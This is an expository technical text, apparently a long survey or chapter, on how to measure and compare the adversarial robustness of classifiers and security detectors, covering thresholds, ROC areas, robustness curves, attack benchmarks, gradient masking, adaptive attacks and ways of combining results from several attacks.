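Alatawi's defence, an ensemble of LightGBM models with adversarial training, scores 0.98. Ordinary ensembles average 0.74, and single models with adversarial training average 0.80. The defence's balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.98, and its attack success rate is 0.03. It stopped seven of the eight attacks completely but let through 27% of the flows altered with the eighth, ZOO.

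The 0.98 can't be compared directly with the undefended detectors' scores, because the defended ensemble has three classes (normal, attack and adversarial). Guessing among three classes gives a balanced accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for two. Altered flows also make up a third of the weight in balanced accuracy, up from about a quarter. If the ensemble labels an altered flow "attack", balanced accuracy and macro-F1 count this as a mistake, even though the flow still sets off an alarm.

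These differences make the three-class task harder, but the ensemble had also trained on 820,903 flows altered by the same eight methods. Those methods leave recognisable traces, since a second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which method had altered a flow. For a fair comparison, Alatawi could merge "attack" and "adversarial" into one malicious class and recompute the index. The attack success rate doesn't need this correction, because it counts only altered flows that a model labels normal. Its fall from 0.56 to 0.03 is therefore a real improvement against these altered flows, which Alatawi did not design to evade the defence.

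### Thresholds and false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, increases both recall and the number of false alarms. Montaruli's group ran their final detector on about 92,000 PyPI releases, without adding an attack, and showed how wide the choice of threshold is.

| False-alarm rate allowed | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.30% | 27,478 | 70.14% |
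| 10% | 90.74% | 9,152 | 90.03% |
| 1% | 83.33% | 781 | 99.11% |
| 0.1% | 42.59% | 81 | 99.78% |
| 0.05% | 35.65% | 35 | 99.81% |

Accuracy is highest at the strictest setting, where the detector misses nearly two thirds of the malicious releases. PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for checking alerts, so Montaruli and colleagues chose the 0.1% setting for them. A company that watches only the packages it uses can use the 10% setting.

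The threshold also affects how well an attack works. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked Windows malware detectors with PGD. Against one defended model, the attack succeeded on 40% of files at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. A developer could therefore make a detector look more than twice as robust by accepting four times as many false alarms. Li's group attacked only malware that every model in the comparison had detected, so the files differed somewhat between the three settings, which may account for part of the difference in success rates.

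Recall under attack should therefore be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues do this by setting each model's threshold on benign files kept out of training. The threshold must then stay fixed during the attack, because a real operator could not adjust it to altered files that had not yet arrived.

False alarms cancel out of the fall for a single detector with a fixed threshold, but they still matter when comparing detectors. In Longari's tests on random messages, before any evasion, CANdito had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.78, while a smaller network had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.45. CANdito caught more of the attacks, with fewer false alarms for each one caught, but the fall in recall doesn't measure this difference.

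### Areas under curves

A tester can also measure performance across all thresholds with the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at each one. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The fall in the area under the ROC curve measures how much an attack has mixed the scores of the two classes. Suppose 1% of benign files score above 0.50 and 2% score above 0.49, with none as high as 0.90. Every malicious file scores 0.90 before an attack and 0.49 after it. With a threshold of 0.50, recall falls from 1 to 0, but the area falls only from 1 to 0.98 because the malicious files still score higher than nearly all benign ones. An operator who could accept false alarms on 2% of benign files could lower the threshold and catch every malicious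 file again. If the attack had pushed the malicious scores to the middle of the benign scores, recall would still fall to 0, but the area would be about 0.5 and no threshold would help much.

The area can also make an attack look harmless. Most of it comes from false-alarm rates that no operator would accept, and when the rate is limited to 1%, every malicious file in this example gets through. Some attacks also stop as soon as the score drops below the threshold, including the algorithms of Longari's group for altering messages and MalGuise, an attack on program files that Li's group used. The altered inputs can end up just under the threshold, where they barely reduce the area. If the operator lowered the threshold, the attacker could run the algorithm for longer. The fall in area is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the attack kept lowering the scores after it had succeeded.

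*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) prefers the area under the precision-recall curve when malicious inputs are rare, and reports the ROC area and the false-alarm rate beside it. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which matters to the people who check them. But it changes with the malicious share of the test set, as it did for QDA. A fall in the precision-recall area is therefore meaningful only if the malicious share is the same before and under attack, whereas the ROC area doesn't depend on that share.

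## How severity depends on the strength of the attack

A severity figure describes one model under one attack, with one budget, on one data set. Changing only the data set can change the figure substantially. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. At a budget of 8/255, it lists a model whose accuracy falls from 93.25% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 70.69% under attack, a fall of 22.56 points. With the same training method and network design on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, accuracy falls from 75.22% to 42.66%, or 32.56 points.

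### Accuracy at every budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) treats robustness as a function of the attack budget ε instead of measuring it at one chosen value. The curve shows the share of inputs that the model still gets right at each ε, starting from clean accuracy at ε = 0. It never rises as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change. Severity at a given budget is the drop in accuracy from the start of the curve to that point.

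Suppose models M and N have these accuracies, with the budget in steps of 1/255:

| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of M | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy of N | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Severity for M | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Severity for N | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

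With an attack budget of 4, M is more accurate than N and loses less accuracy. At 6, M is still more accurate but has lost more. At 8, N is more accurate and has lost less. Two testers could therefore recommend different models without either making a mistake, if one reports only the result at 4 and the other only the result at 8.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* gives a theoretical example of two linear classifiers on the same artificial data. The first averages many input values that each favour the correct class by a small amount, η. It is very accurate on clean data, but an attacker who can shift every value by 2η can move the average as far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary as it was on the correct side. The second relies on a single value that is wrong more often but lies far from the decision boundary, so it is less accurate on clean data but keeps its accuracy at every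 attack budget below 1.

The order in which two models rank can depend on the strength of the attack. Near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a small five-layer network classifies 44.73% of clean images correctly and 32.64% under attack at 8/255. A much larger network gets 92.80% and 29.35%, but ranks one place lower because RobustBench sorts by accuracy at 8/255. With a small enough attack budget, the order would be reversed.

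*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the choice of attack budget and distance measure can heavily bias robustness rankings, and that a suitable budget depends on the data. It recommends whole curves of accuracy against budget as the standard tool. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already used such curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks. Even so, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes accuracy at one fixed budget as the standard result to report, and argues that evaluations should be based on the curve instead.

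Computing time is part of the reason. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool gives the whole curve in one run, since the tester only has to sort the distances it finds. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the tester has to run the attack again at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget on each input. Strong attacks of either kind take a long time on large models and data sets.

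Only experiments can show how far a result at one budget carries over to another. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones. Under PGD, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, the network trained at ε = 0.1 was moderately robust, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 held up well even at larger budgets. The paper concludes that robustness is highly specific to the budget.

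*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found more continuity between attack budgets. For 40 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features, it measured what share of the inputs that survived one budget failed at a larger one. A score measured at ε = 0.10 ranked the encoders in much the same order as their failure shares between 0.10 and 0.15, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The average correlation over ten pairs of budgets was 0.62. The prediction was least useful from 0.30 to 0.40, because most encoders failed at the larger budget anyway.

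### Replacing the curve with one number

The area under the curve, up to some largest budget, takes every smaller budget into account. Dividing the area by that largest budget gives the model's average accuracy over the range, so

average severity = A0 − area / largest budget

If straight lines join the points in the table, the area under the accuracy curve up to a budget of 8 is 6.13 for M and 5.50 for N, so their average accuracies are 0.77 and 0.69. Up to a budget of 16, the areas are 7.07 and 8.54 and the averages are 0.44 and 0.53, which puts N ahead. The area therefore still depends on the choice of maximum budget.

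Continuing until accuracy reaches zero avoids that choice. The area then equals the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, where inputs the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. This is close to the distance-based severity that Buzhinsky's group describe and shares the drawback that extra margin on safe inputs raises the score.

The area also depends on clean accuracy, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that it is unfair to compare areas between models with different clean accuracies. Up to a budget of 8, M has a larger area than N but also a higher average severity, 0.17 against 0.13. As with a single budget, the more accurate model can lose more accuracy under attack.

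The median distance to failure is the budget at which the model gets half of the inputs wrong. It is about 7 steps for M and about 9 for N. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance for attacks without a budget, because their success rate should always be 100% and is therefore uninformative. The median is easy to understand and a few extreme inputs can't distort it, but it describes only one point on the curve. M's median would still be about 7 if its accuracy at a budget of 4 were 0.70 instead of 0.85.

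The median distance is also unreliable for inaccurate models. RobustBench's five-layer network misclassifies more than half of the clean images, so its median distance is zero if those images count. The larger network has a median above zero, even though it is less accurate than the five-layer network under attack at 8/255.

### Budgets in different norms

RobustBench keeps separate rankings for different distances. Its CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ uses a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and the one for L2 uses 0.5. Because these budgets measure distance differently, their ratio is not a measure of how much stronger one attack is than the other.

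A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255, the full L∞ budget, moves the image an L2 distance of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times an L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so no conversion makes them equivalent. A model can resist faint changes to every pixel and still be vulnerable to large changes in a few.

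The L2 distance also depends on how many colour values an image has. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255 produces an L2 distance of about 6.1, even though the L∞ budget is half as large as on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare a defence against L∞ attacks with one against L0 attacks. They also ask attackers to stay within the defender's stated budget. If a defender claims resistance to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with an L∞ change of 0.1 may show that the defence has limited practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

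### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack finds no adversarial example for an input, either none exists within the budget or the search missed it. Random testing rarely shows which is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Stronger attacks tighten this bound but usually take more computing time, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

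Measured severity is a lower bound on the true fall in accuracy, so a better attack can only raise it. Someone who wants a model to look robust therefore benefits from a poor attack, and can run one without intending to deceive.

For some models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. RobustBench reports that its five-layer network provably keeps an accuracy of at least 32.24% at 8/255, while the best attack reduces it to 32.64%. The true figure lies between these two, so the severity is between 12.09 and 12.49 points, and only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. The proof also confirms that this network is more robust at 8/255 than its larger neighbour, whose accuracy has already fallen to 29.35%, below the smaller network's proven minimum.

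Proofs of this kind usually need a network designed for them, and this one classifies fewer than half of clean images correctly. As Carlini and colleagues note, the proofs also hold only for the images tested, not for new ones. For nearly every other entry on the leaderboard, the accuracy under attack is only an upper bound.

### Measuring the attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared how well different attacks search, testing 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations, so that no attack could do better simply by running longer.

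For every image, Cinà's group took the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. These distances form the curve of a best known attack. They then scored each attack by comparing areas, where the largest budget is the one at which the best known attack brings accuracy to zero:

optimality = (A0 × largest budget − area for this attack) / (A0 × largest budget − area for the best known attack)

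An attack's optimality is its severity summed over all budgets, divided by the same sum for the best known attack. Suppose that, up to a budget of 16, the area under model M's accuracy curve is 15.04 without an attack, 7.07 under the best known attack and 9.06 under a weaker one. The weaker attack's optimality is (15.04 − 9.06) / (15.04 − 7.07), or 0.75. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality over several models.

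Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the two versions of APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 97.6% and 97.5%. The weakest versions of FGSM and DeepFool scored 62.9% and 46.8%. No attack reached 100% in any of the rankings, so each missed some smaller changes that another attack found.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. For L1, a distance that adds up the sizes of all the changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version restarted its search five times by default instead of once, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, however, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 97%.

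The weak ART version of the attack fooled the model on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images, against 100% for the original, but it needed much larger changes to the images. Reporting success rates without a limit on the size of the changes would have hidden most of this difference. Under a realistic limit, the weak version would have made the same classifier look far more robust.

AttackBench can't measure how close the best known attack is to the true optimum. If all 102 implementations fail to find the same adversarial example, every score is too high. Because the number of passes is limited, a low score may also be due to unsuitable default settings, as with ART, rather than a flaw in the method.

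Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, reached a less clear-cut result with a larger set of attacks. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven data sets, against models with and without adversarial training, and counted computing time as part of the attacker's budget. Like Cinà's group, they ranked each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget.

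The most effective attacks varied heavily with the kind of data, the threat model, and whether the model had adversarial training. The benefit of each part of an attack also depended on the other parts. Cinà's group, by contrast, found a handful of attacks that did well nearly everywhere, but they tested only image classifiers. An attack that ranks first on ordinary photographs is therefore a reasonable choice for another photograph classifier but a doubtful one for an intrusion detector. When one attack lowers two models' accuracy by different amounts, part of the difference may come from how well the attack suits each model.

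### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can also fail because the defence interferes with its search. Some defences make the gradient tiny, noisy or misleading without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. This can happen by accident, for instance when a defence rounds its inputs or adds random noise. Training on FGSM examples can also cause it, because the network may learn to make FGSM's single step ineffective.

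Measured severity then falls, even though the model is as vulnerable as before. An attacker can still find the weakness by querying the model, transferring examples from a similar model, or using a different loss.

Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without adaptive attacks fundamentally flawed. Even the strongest existing attacks have settings that suit existing defences, and they may work poorly on a new one. An adaptive attacker asks why the usual attack might fail on a particular defence and changes the attack accordingly. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence as a bare minimum that gives little evidence of how the defence will fare against later attacks.

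RobustBench shows what an adaptive attack can do to a published gain. The leaderboard tests every model with the same AutoAttack, but RobustBench also accepts stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations from outside researchers, and these count towards the ranking whenever they lower a model's accuracy. Four entries add a defensive component to a model that the leaderboard also lists without it:

| Original model | Accuracy under attack without the component | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
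|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four models appeared to improve on the originals under AutoAttack, but did slightly worse than them under attacks better suited to the added component. For the third model, the better attack combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples transferred from the original model, which had no added component to mask its gradients. The losses in the first and last rows are only about half a point, so it is safest to conclude that the component made no real difference there.

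The first model in the table also leads the CIFAR-10 ranking. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack, a fall of 19.97 points. The 2018 entry from Mądry's group falls by 43.10 points, and an undefended network falls from 94.78% to zero. The five-layer network in 92nd place has the smallest fall on the list, 12.09 points, but its accuracy on clean images was already low. According to Bunzel, the newest of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models dates from 2024.

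### Sanity checks

Some errors leave traces in the results. Carlini and colleagues list comparisons whose outcome a tester can predict in advance:

| Comparison | Expected result | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps against a single step | Many steps lower accuracy further | The many-step attack has an error or poor settings |
| A larger budget against a smaller one | The larger budget gives more successes | The attack doesn't use its budget properly |
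| No limit on the budget | Accuracy reaches zero | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly |
| Twice as many steps | The success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Full access against queries or transfer | Full access gives more successes | The defence masks its gradients |
| A gradient attack against random noise of the same size | Noise succeeds less often | The attack misses examples that are easy to find |
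| The same model without its defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than the defence is blocking the attack |

The images themselves also limit how strong an attack a model can withstand. The median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim of median robustness above 9 is not credible. On CIFAR-10, L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable, so if a model still appears accurate at that strength, the attack was probably faulty.

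At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Attacks on some defences have needed a million gradient steps. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has little reason to stop early.

A weaker attack can slightly outperform a stronger one by chance, as in Zaro's network traffic experiment, where a query attack beat a full-access attack by a few points on a smaller sample. Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences had not met every item on the full checklist.

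### Planting a known weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by running it where adversarial examples are known to exist. For each test image, they create one group of altered images well inside the budget and another at its edge. They then replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to give the two groups different labels. The clean image belongs to the inner group, so every image at the edge is a known adversarial example.

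They then run the defence's original evaluation on this modified network. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. An attack that fails this test can't support a claim of robustness, because it has missed adversarial examples that are known to exist. Random guessing within the budget serves as a control. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed a test of whether the attack could find adversarial examples planted in advance. In one evaluation, the attack found them only 4% of the time. Zimmermann's group traced this to a coding error that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. When the error was fixed and the attack ran for 75 steps instead of 20, accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less, so the original evaluation had understated the severity by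 at least 59 percentage points.

Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its evaluation included only attacks on the classifier. An adaptive attack designed to evade the detector as well cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. On a third defence, three attacks reduced accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%, and only the last worked reliably on harder versions of the test.

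Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the planted examples were so plentiful that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. The other used a sound attack but directed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it, which raised accuracy under attack. Testers use the predicted label to prevent label leaking, but when they do, they need to skip inputs the model already misclassifies. The planted test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified network makes no errors on clean images.

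A pass is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also fell short of 95%, which suggests that even the lower accuracies they produced are too high.

### When an adaptive attack raises accuracy

*ADS Guard* (Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun, 2026) defends networks that use temperature, carbon dioxide and other sensor readings to work out whether a room is occupied or how full a building is. The defence is a purifier, a separate network that compresses and rebuilds the readings before they reach the classifier. The attacker computes changes to the readings against the classifier alone in the ordinary test, and through the purifier and classifier together in the adaptive test.

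The table shows accuracy under PGD, averaged over five types of network. The budget was 0.3 standard deviations of each sensor's readings for the first two data sets and 0.2 for Building59, which has three levels of occupancy.

| Data set | No purifier | Purifier, ordinary PGD | Purifier, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Occupancy | 75.4% | 87.4% | 84.3% |
| Room Occupancy | 88.2% | 95.3% | 88.6% |
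| Building59 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 36.1% |

On Building59, the purifier seemed to add 15.5 points, but this benefit fell to 1.6 points under the adaptive attack. On Room Occupancy, it fell from 7.1 points to 0.4. The purifier kept most of its benefit only on the UCI data.

Across FGSM and PGD, accuracy was lower under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one in 26 of 30 comparisons. It was higher in the other 4, all on the UCI data. The largest rise was from 79.04% to 82.46%, for a GRU, a network that reads the sensor data in sequence.

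An attacker who knows about the purifier can always submit the inputs from the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as the ordinary one. A rise like this therefore can't mean that the defence resists informed attackers better than uninformed ones. Chaudhari and colleagues also reject that reading and attribute the rises to the difficulty of the search. The GRU's upper bound thus stays at 79.04%. The rises also cast some doubt on the other 26 adaptive results, because a search that did worse than the ordinary attack in 4 cases may have missed stronger attacks in the others too.

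The attacks on the unprotected networks show a similar weakness. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, but it lowered accuracy slightly less in 4 of 15 cases. PGD ran for only five steps in these standard tests, far fewer than the guidelines recommend, so the true falls in accuracy are probably larger, both with and without the purifier.

How the purifier compares with adversarial training also depends on the attack. Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two on 15 combinations of network and data set, and the purifier had the higher accuracy in 4. However, they used the purifier's accuracy under the ordinary attack. PGD on an adversarially trained classifier already targets the whole defended system, so the comparable figure for the purifier is its accuracy under the adaptive attack. With that figure, adversarial training has the higher accuracy in all 15.

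## How results from several attacks are combined

A tester who runs ten attacks on a model gets ten severities, but readers usually want one. For k attacks with severities S₁ to Sₖ, the common ways to reduce them are:

mean severity = (S₁ + … + Sₖ) / k

weighted mean = w₁S₁ + … + wₖSₖ, with weights that add up to 1

most damaging single attack = the largest of S₁, …, Sₖ

worst case per input = share of inputs that the model gets right when clean but wrong under at least one attack

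Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and each of three attacks makes it misclassify 200 of those 900. Each attack then has a severity of 0.20. The worst-case severity, which counts an input as wrong if any of the attacks succeeds on it, also depends on which inputs each attack succeeds on.

| | All three break the same inputs | Each breaks inputs at random | No two break the same input |
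|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Most damaging single attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worst case per input | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Real attacks probably succeed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, because any of them can easily push an input across a nearby decision boundary. If the attacks skip inputs the model already gets wrong, the worst-case severity, which counts an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it, lies between the largest single severity and the sum of them all, and it can't exceed clean accuracy. Narrowing this range further requires a record of each attack's result on each input, which the published accuracies don't provide.

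AutoAttack reports the worst case per input. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes how RobustBench saves time on this calculation by trying a simple attack first and running a more complex one only on the images that the first fails to fool. Because the later attacks skip images that were already fooled, the run gives no separate severity for the later attacks, and nobody can calculate the mean severity across attacks from it.

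*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), a test platform for security detectors, counts the inputs that a detector classifies correctly in every attacked version. Its formula would also count an input that the detector misclassified when clean, if every attack happened to correct the error. Requiring a correct classification of the clean version as well prevents this.

Some attacks do partial damage, so the tester has to record the lowest score for each input rather than just whether the output was right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on networks that label every pixel of an image, and scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On street scenes, one adversarially trained network scored 33.4% on clean images, 17.2% under the most damaging single attack, and 15.9% when they took the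 worst of the ten attacks for each image. A second network scored 32.7%, 23.1% and 21.8%, and a different attack was the most damaging. Adding the other nine attacks lowered each network's score by only about 1.3 points more, but a tester who had picked a single attack in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

### How the list of attacks moves the mean

Two attacks with severities of 0.60 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.55. If the tester adds two weak attacks with severities of 0.05 each, the mean drops to 0.30, although the model is the same and an attacker can still use the strong attacks. The most damaging attack still has a severity of 0.60, and the worst case per input is still at least that high. A developer can nearly halve the mean by adding weak attacks, which also makes the evaluation look more thorough. Near copies of a strong attack raise the mean, so adding two more versions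 of the first attack to the original pair would bring it to 0.575.

Halmosi's group used ten attacks, two of which were versions of DAG with different step sizes. Neither version lowered the accuracy of the first network above. The mean fall in accuracy is 8.6 points over all ten attacks and 10.8 without the two versions of DAG. The largest fall is 16.2 points with or without them.

A mean can also overstate the robustness of a defence that stops most attacks but not all. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) attacked two networks that read handwritten digits, one with ordinary training and an adversarially trained one from Mądry's group. The table gives their accuracy with an L2 budget of 1.5.

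| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% |
| FGM (the L2 version of FGSM) | 73% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 70% | 94% |
| BIM (an iterated form of FGM) | 50% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 99% | 98% |
| Pointwise (a query attack) | 96% | 80% |
| Boundary (a query attack) | 76% | 52% |
| Mean of the six attacks | 77% | 86% |
| Worst case per input | 50% | 52% |

The adversarially trained network does much better than the ordinary one on mean severity, at 13 points against 22, but only slightly better in the worst case per input, where the falls are 47 and 49 points. The three gradient attacks barely reduced the accuracy of the defended network, and Saralajew and colleagues suspect that its training had masked its gradients. Each attack that fails because of masking lowers the mean severity, but one attack that gets around the masking is enough to make the worst-case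 fall large.

Zhang, Liu and Dong found a more extreme example in an intrusion detector trained on examples from several attacks at once, with each attack weighted equally. It withstood about 98% of attempts with each of five attacks but only 4.91% with JSMA, which changes a few influential features. The average was 83%, but an intruder who knew of the weakness would use JSMA and get through 95% of the time. The group then searched for training weights that maximised the share of inputs the detector got right under all the attacks together. With those weights, it withstood at least 98% of attempts with every attack.

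### Which attacker each figure describes

A weighted mean is the right figure when the tester knows how often attackers use each method. Suppose 70% of the spammers who try to evade a filter misspell words, which has a severity of 0.10, and 30% hide extra text, which has a severity of 0.40. The expected fall on their messages is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19. A plain mean would give 0.25, because equal weights amount to a claim that both methods are equally common. Testers seldom have evidence for such a claim. (Alatawi's Robustness Index also has weights, but they apply to different measures of performance, not to different attacks.)

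Even a measured mix of attacks may change. Once spammers notice that hidden text works better, more of them will switch to it, and the expected fall in accuracy will rise from 0.19 towards 0.40. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide only for attackers who don't adapt to the model, such as those who run the same tools against thousands of targets.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes between the expected error, used when the frequency of each attack is known, and the worst case, defined as the largest error over all attacks. This worst case assumes an attacker who picks one method and uses it on every input. The worst case per input assumes a stronger attacker, who picks the best method for each input.

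To pick the best method for each input, an attacker must know which one will work. An attacker with full access to the model can check in advance, and one with query access can find out by trying. In a transfer attack, the attacker may have only one attempt and no feedback before it. If three attacks break entirely different inputs, as in the last column of the first table, an attacker with full access gets a severity of 0.60, but one who must choose blindly gets 0.20. The worst case per input is still a sound basis for a security claim, since attackers may gain access to the model, but it overstates what they can do without access or feedback.

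An attacker might also blend several attacks into one altered input. Zhang, Liu and Dong averaged the changes from two query attacks. On network traffic, the blend was about 10 points less effective than the better of the two, while on Twitter spam it beat both by 10 to 15 points against two of the models. They then tuned the blend's weights to the target and tested it against detectors with three kinds of adversarial training on four data sets. In all twelve cases, its result was identical to that of the most damaging single attack, apparently because the tuning gave that attack all the weight. An attacker who used different attacks for different inputs might have done better.

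### Averages of relative falls

For one model on one test set, averaging the relative falls gives the same result as taking the relative fall of the average accuracy under attack, because every ratio has the same clean accuracy as its denominator. The results differ when clean accuracy varies, as it does across data sets or models.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
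| Data set 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| Data set 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.667 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.500 or 0.417 |

The mean of the two relative falls is 0.500, but the relative fall from the average clean accuracy to the average accuracy under attack is 0.25/0.60, or 0.417. The first figure weights the data sets equally, while the second gives data set 1 three times the weight because its clean accuracy is three times as high.

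The average performance drop rate for language models is a mean of ratios, so a few tiny baselines could lower Vicuna's average to −1.39. Adding up the scores before dividing would have given those baselines almost no weight, but that works only when the scores share a unit, and those in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark don't.

The order of averaging also greatly affected the results for one of the segmentation networks that Halmosi's group attacked. The overlap score for a class is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that have the label in the prediction, the truth or both. The usual method adds up the pixels over all images before dividing, so large objects dominate. By that method, the network's score fell from 72.1% to 32.8%. When the group scored each image separately and averaged the results, it fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. The attacks had erased many small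 objects, such as distant birds, which had little effect on the score under the usual method.

### Making different kinds of attack comparable

An average over attacks also depends on how strong the tester makes each one. Saralajew's group report worst-case accuracy separately for each distance. With budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 1.5 for L2 and 12 pixels for L0, the adversarially trained digit network kept 93%, 52% and 1% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 0%, 50% and 73%. Averaged over the three distances, the adversarially trained network scores 49% and the ordinary one 41%.

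That lead depends on the budget of 12 pixels. For at least half of the digits, the attacks on the defended network had to change four or more pixels, so a budget of three would have left it with an L0 accuracy of at least 50%. Its average would then have been at least 65%, compared with at most 50% for the ordinary network. No conversion between the distances can show which budget is fair.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, match attacks by how hard they are to resist. Their benchmark tests defences on six attacks that the developers are not supposed to have used in training: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, and artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). For each attack A and strength ε, they first train reference networks of one fixed design against that same attack:

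ATA(A, ε) = best accuracy under A at strength ε that a reference network achieves

They then compare the tested model with the reference at six strengths:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies under A) / (sum of the six ATA values)

The final score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks. A model that does as well as networks trained specifically against each attack would score 100.

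The strengths also come from the reference networks. Kang and colleagues start with a strength that barely affects a trained network and keep doubling it until accuracy drops below 25% or the images confuse people. From these they keep the six strengths whose ATA values best match those of an L∞ attack, which range from 84.6% to 12.9% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Fog couldn't be matched well because the reference network was still 64.7% accurate at the strongest setting.

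Adding up the accuracies before dividing keeps the score stable. For the JPEG attack, the ATA values are 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1. Suppose a model scores 80, 75, 65, 45, 12 and 2.2. Its UAR is 279.2/356.2, or 78. Averaging the six ratios instead would give 94, because the model's accuracy at the last strength is twice the reference value, even though both are near zero.

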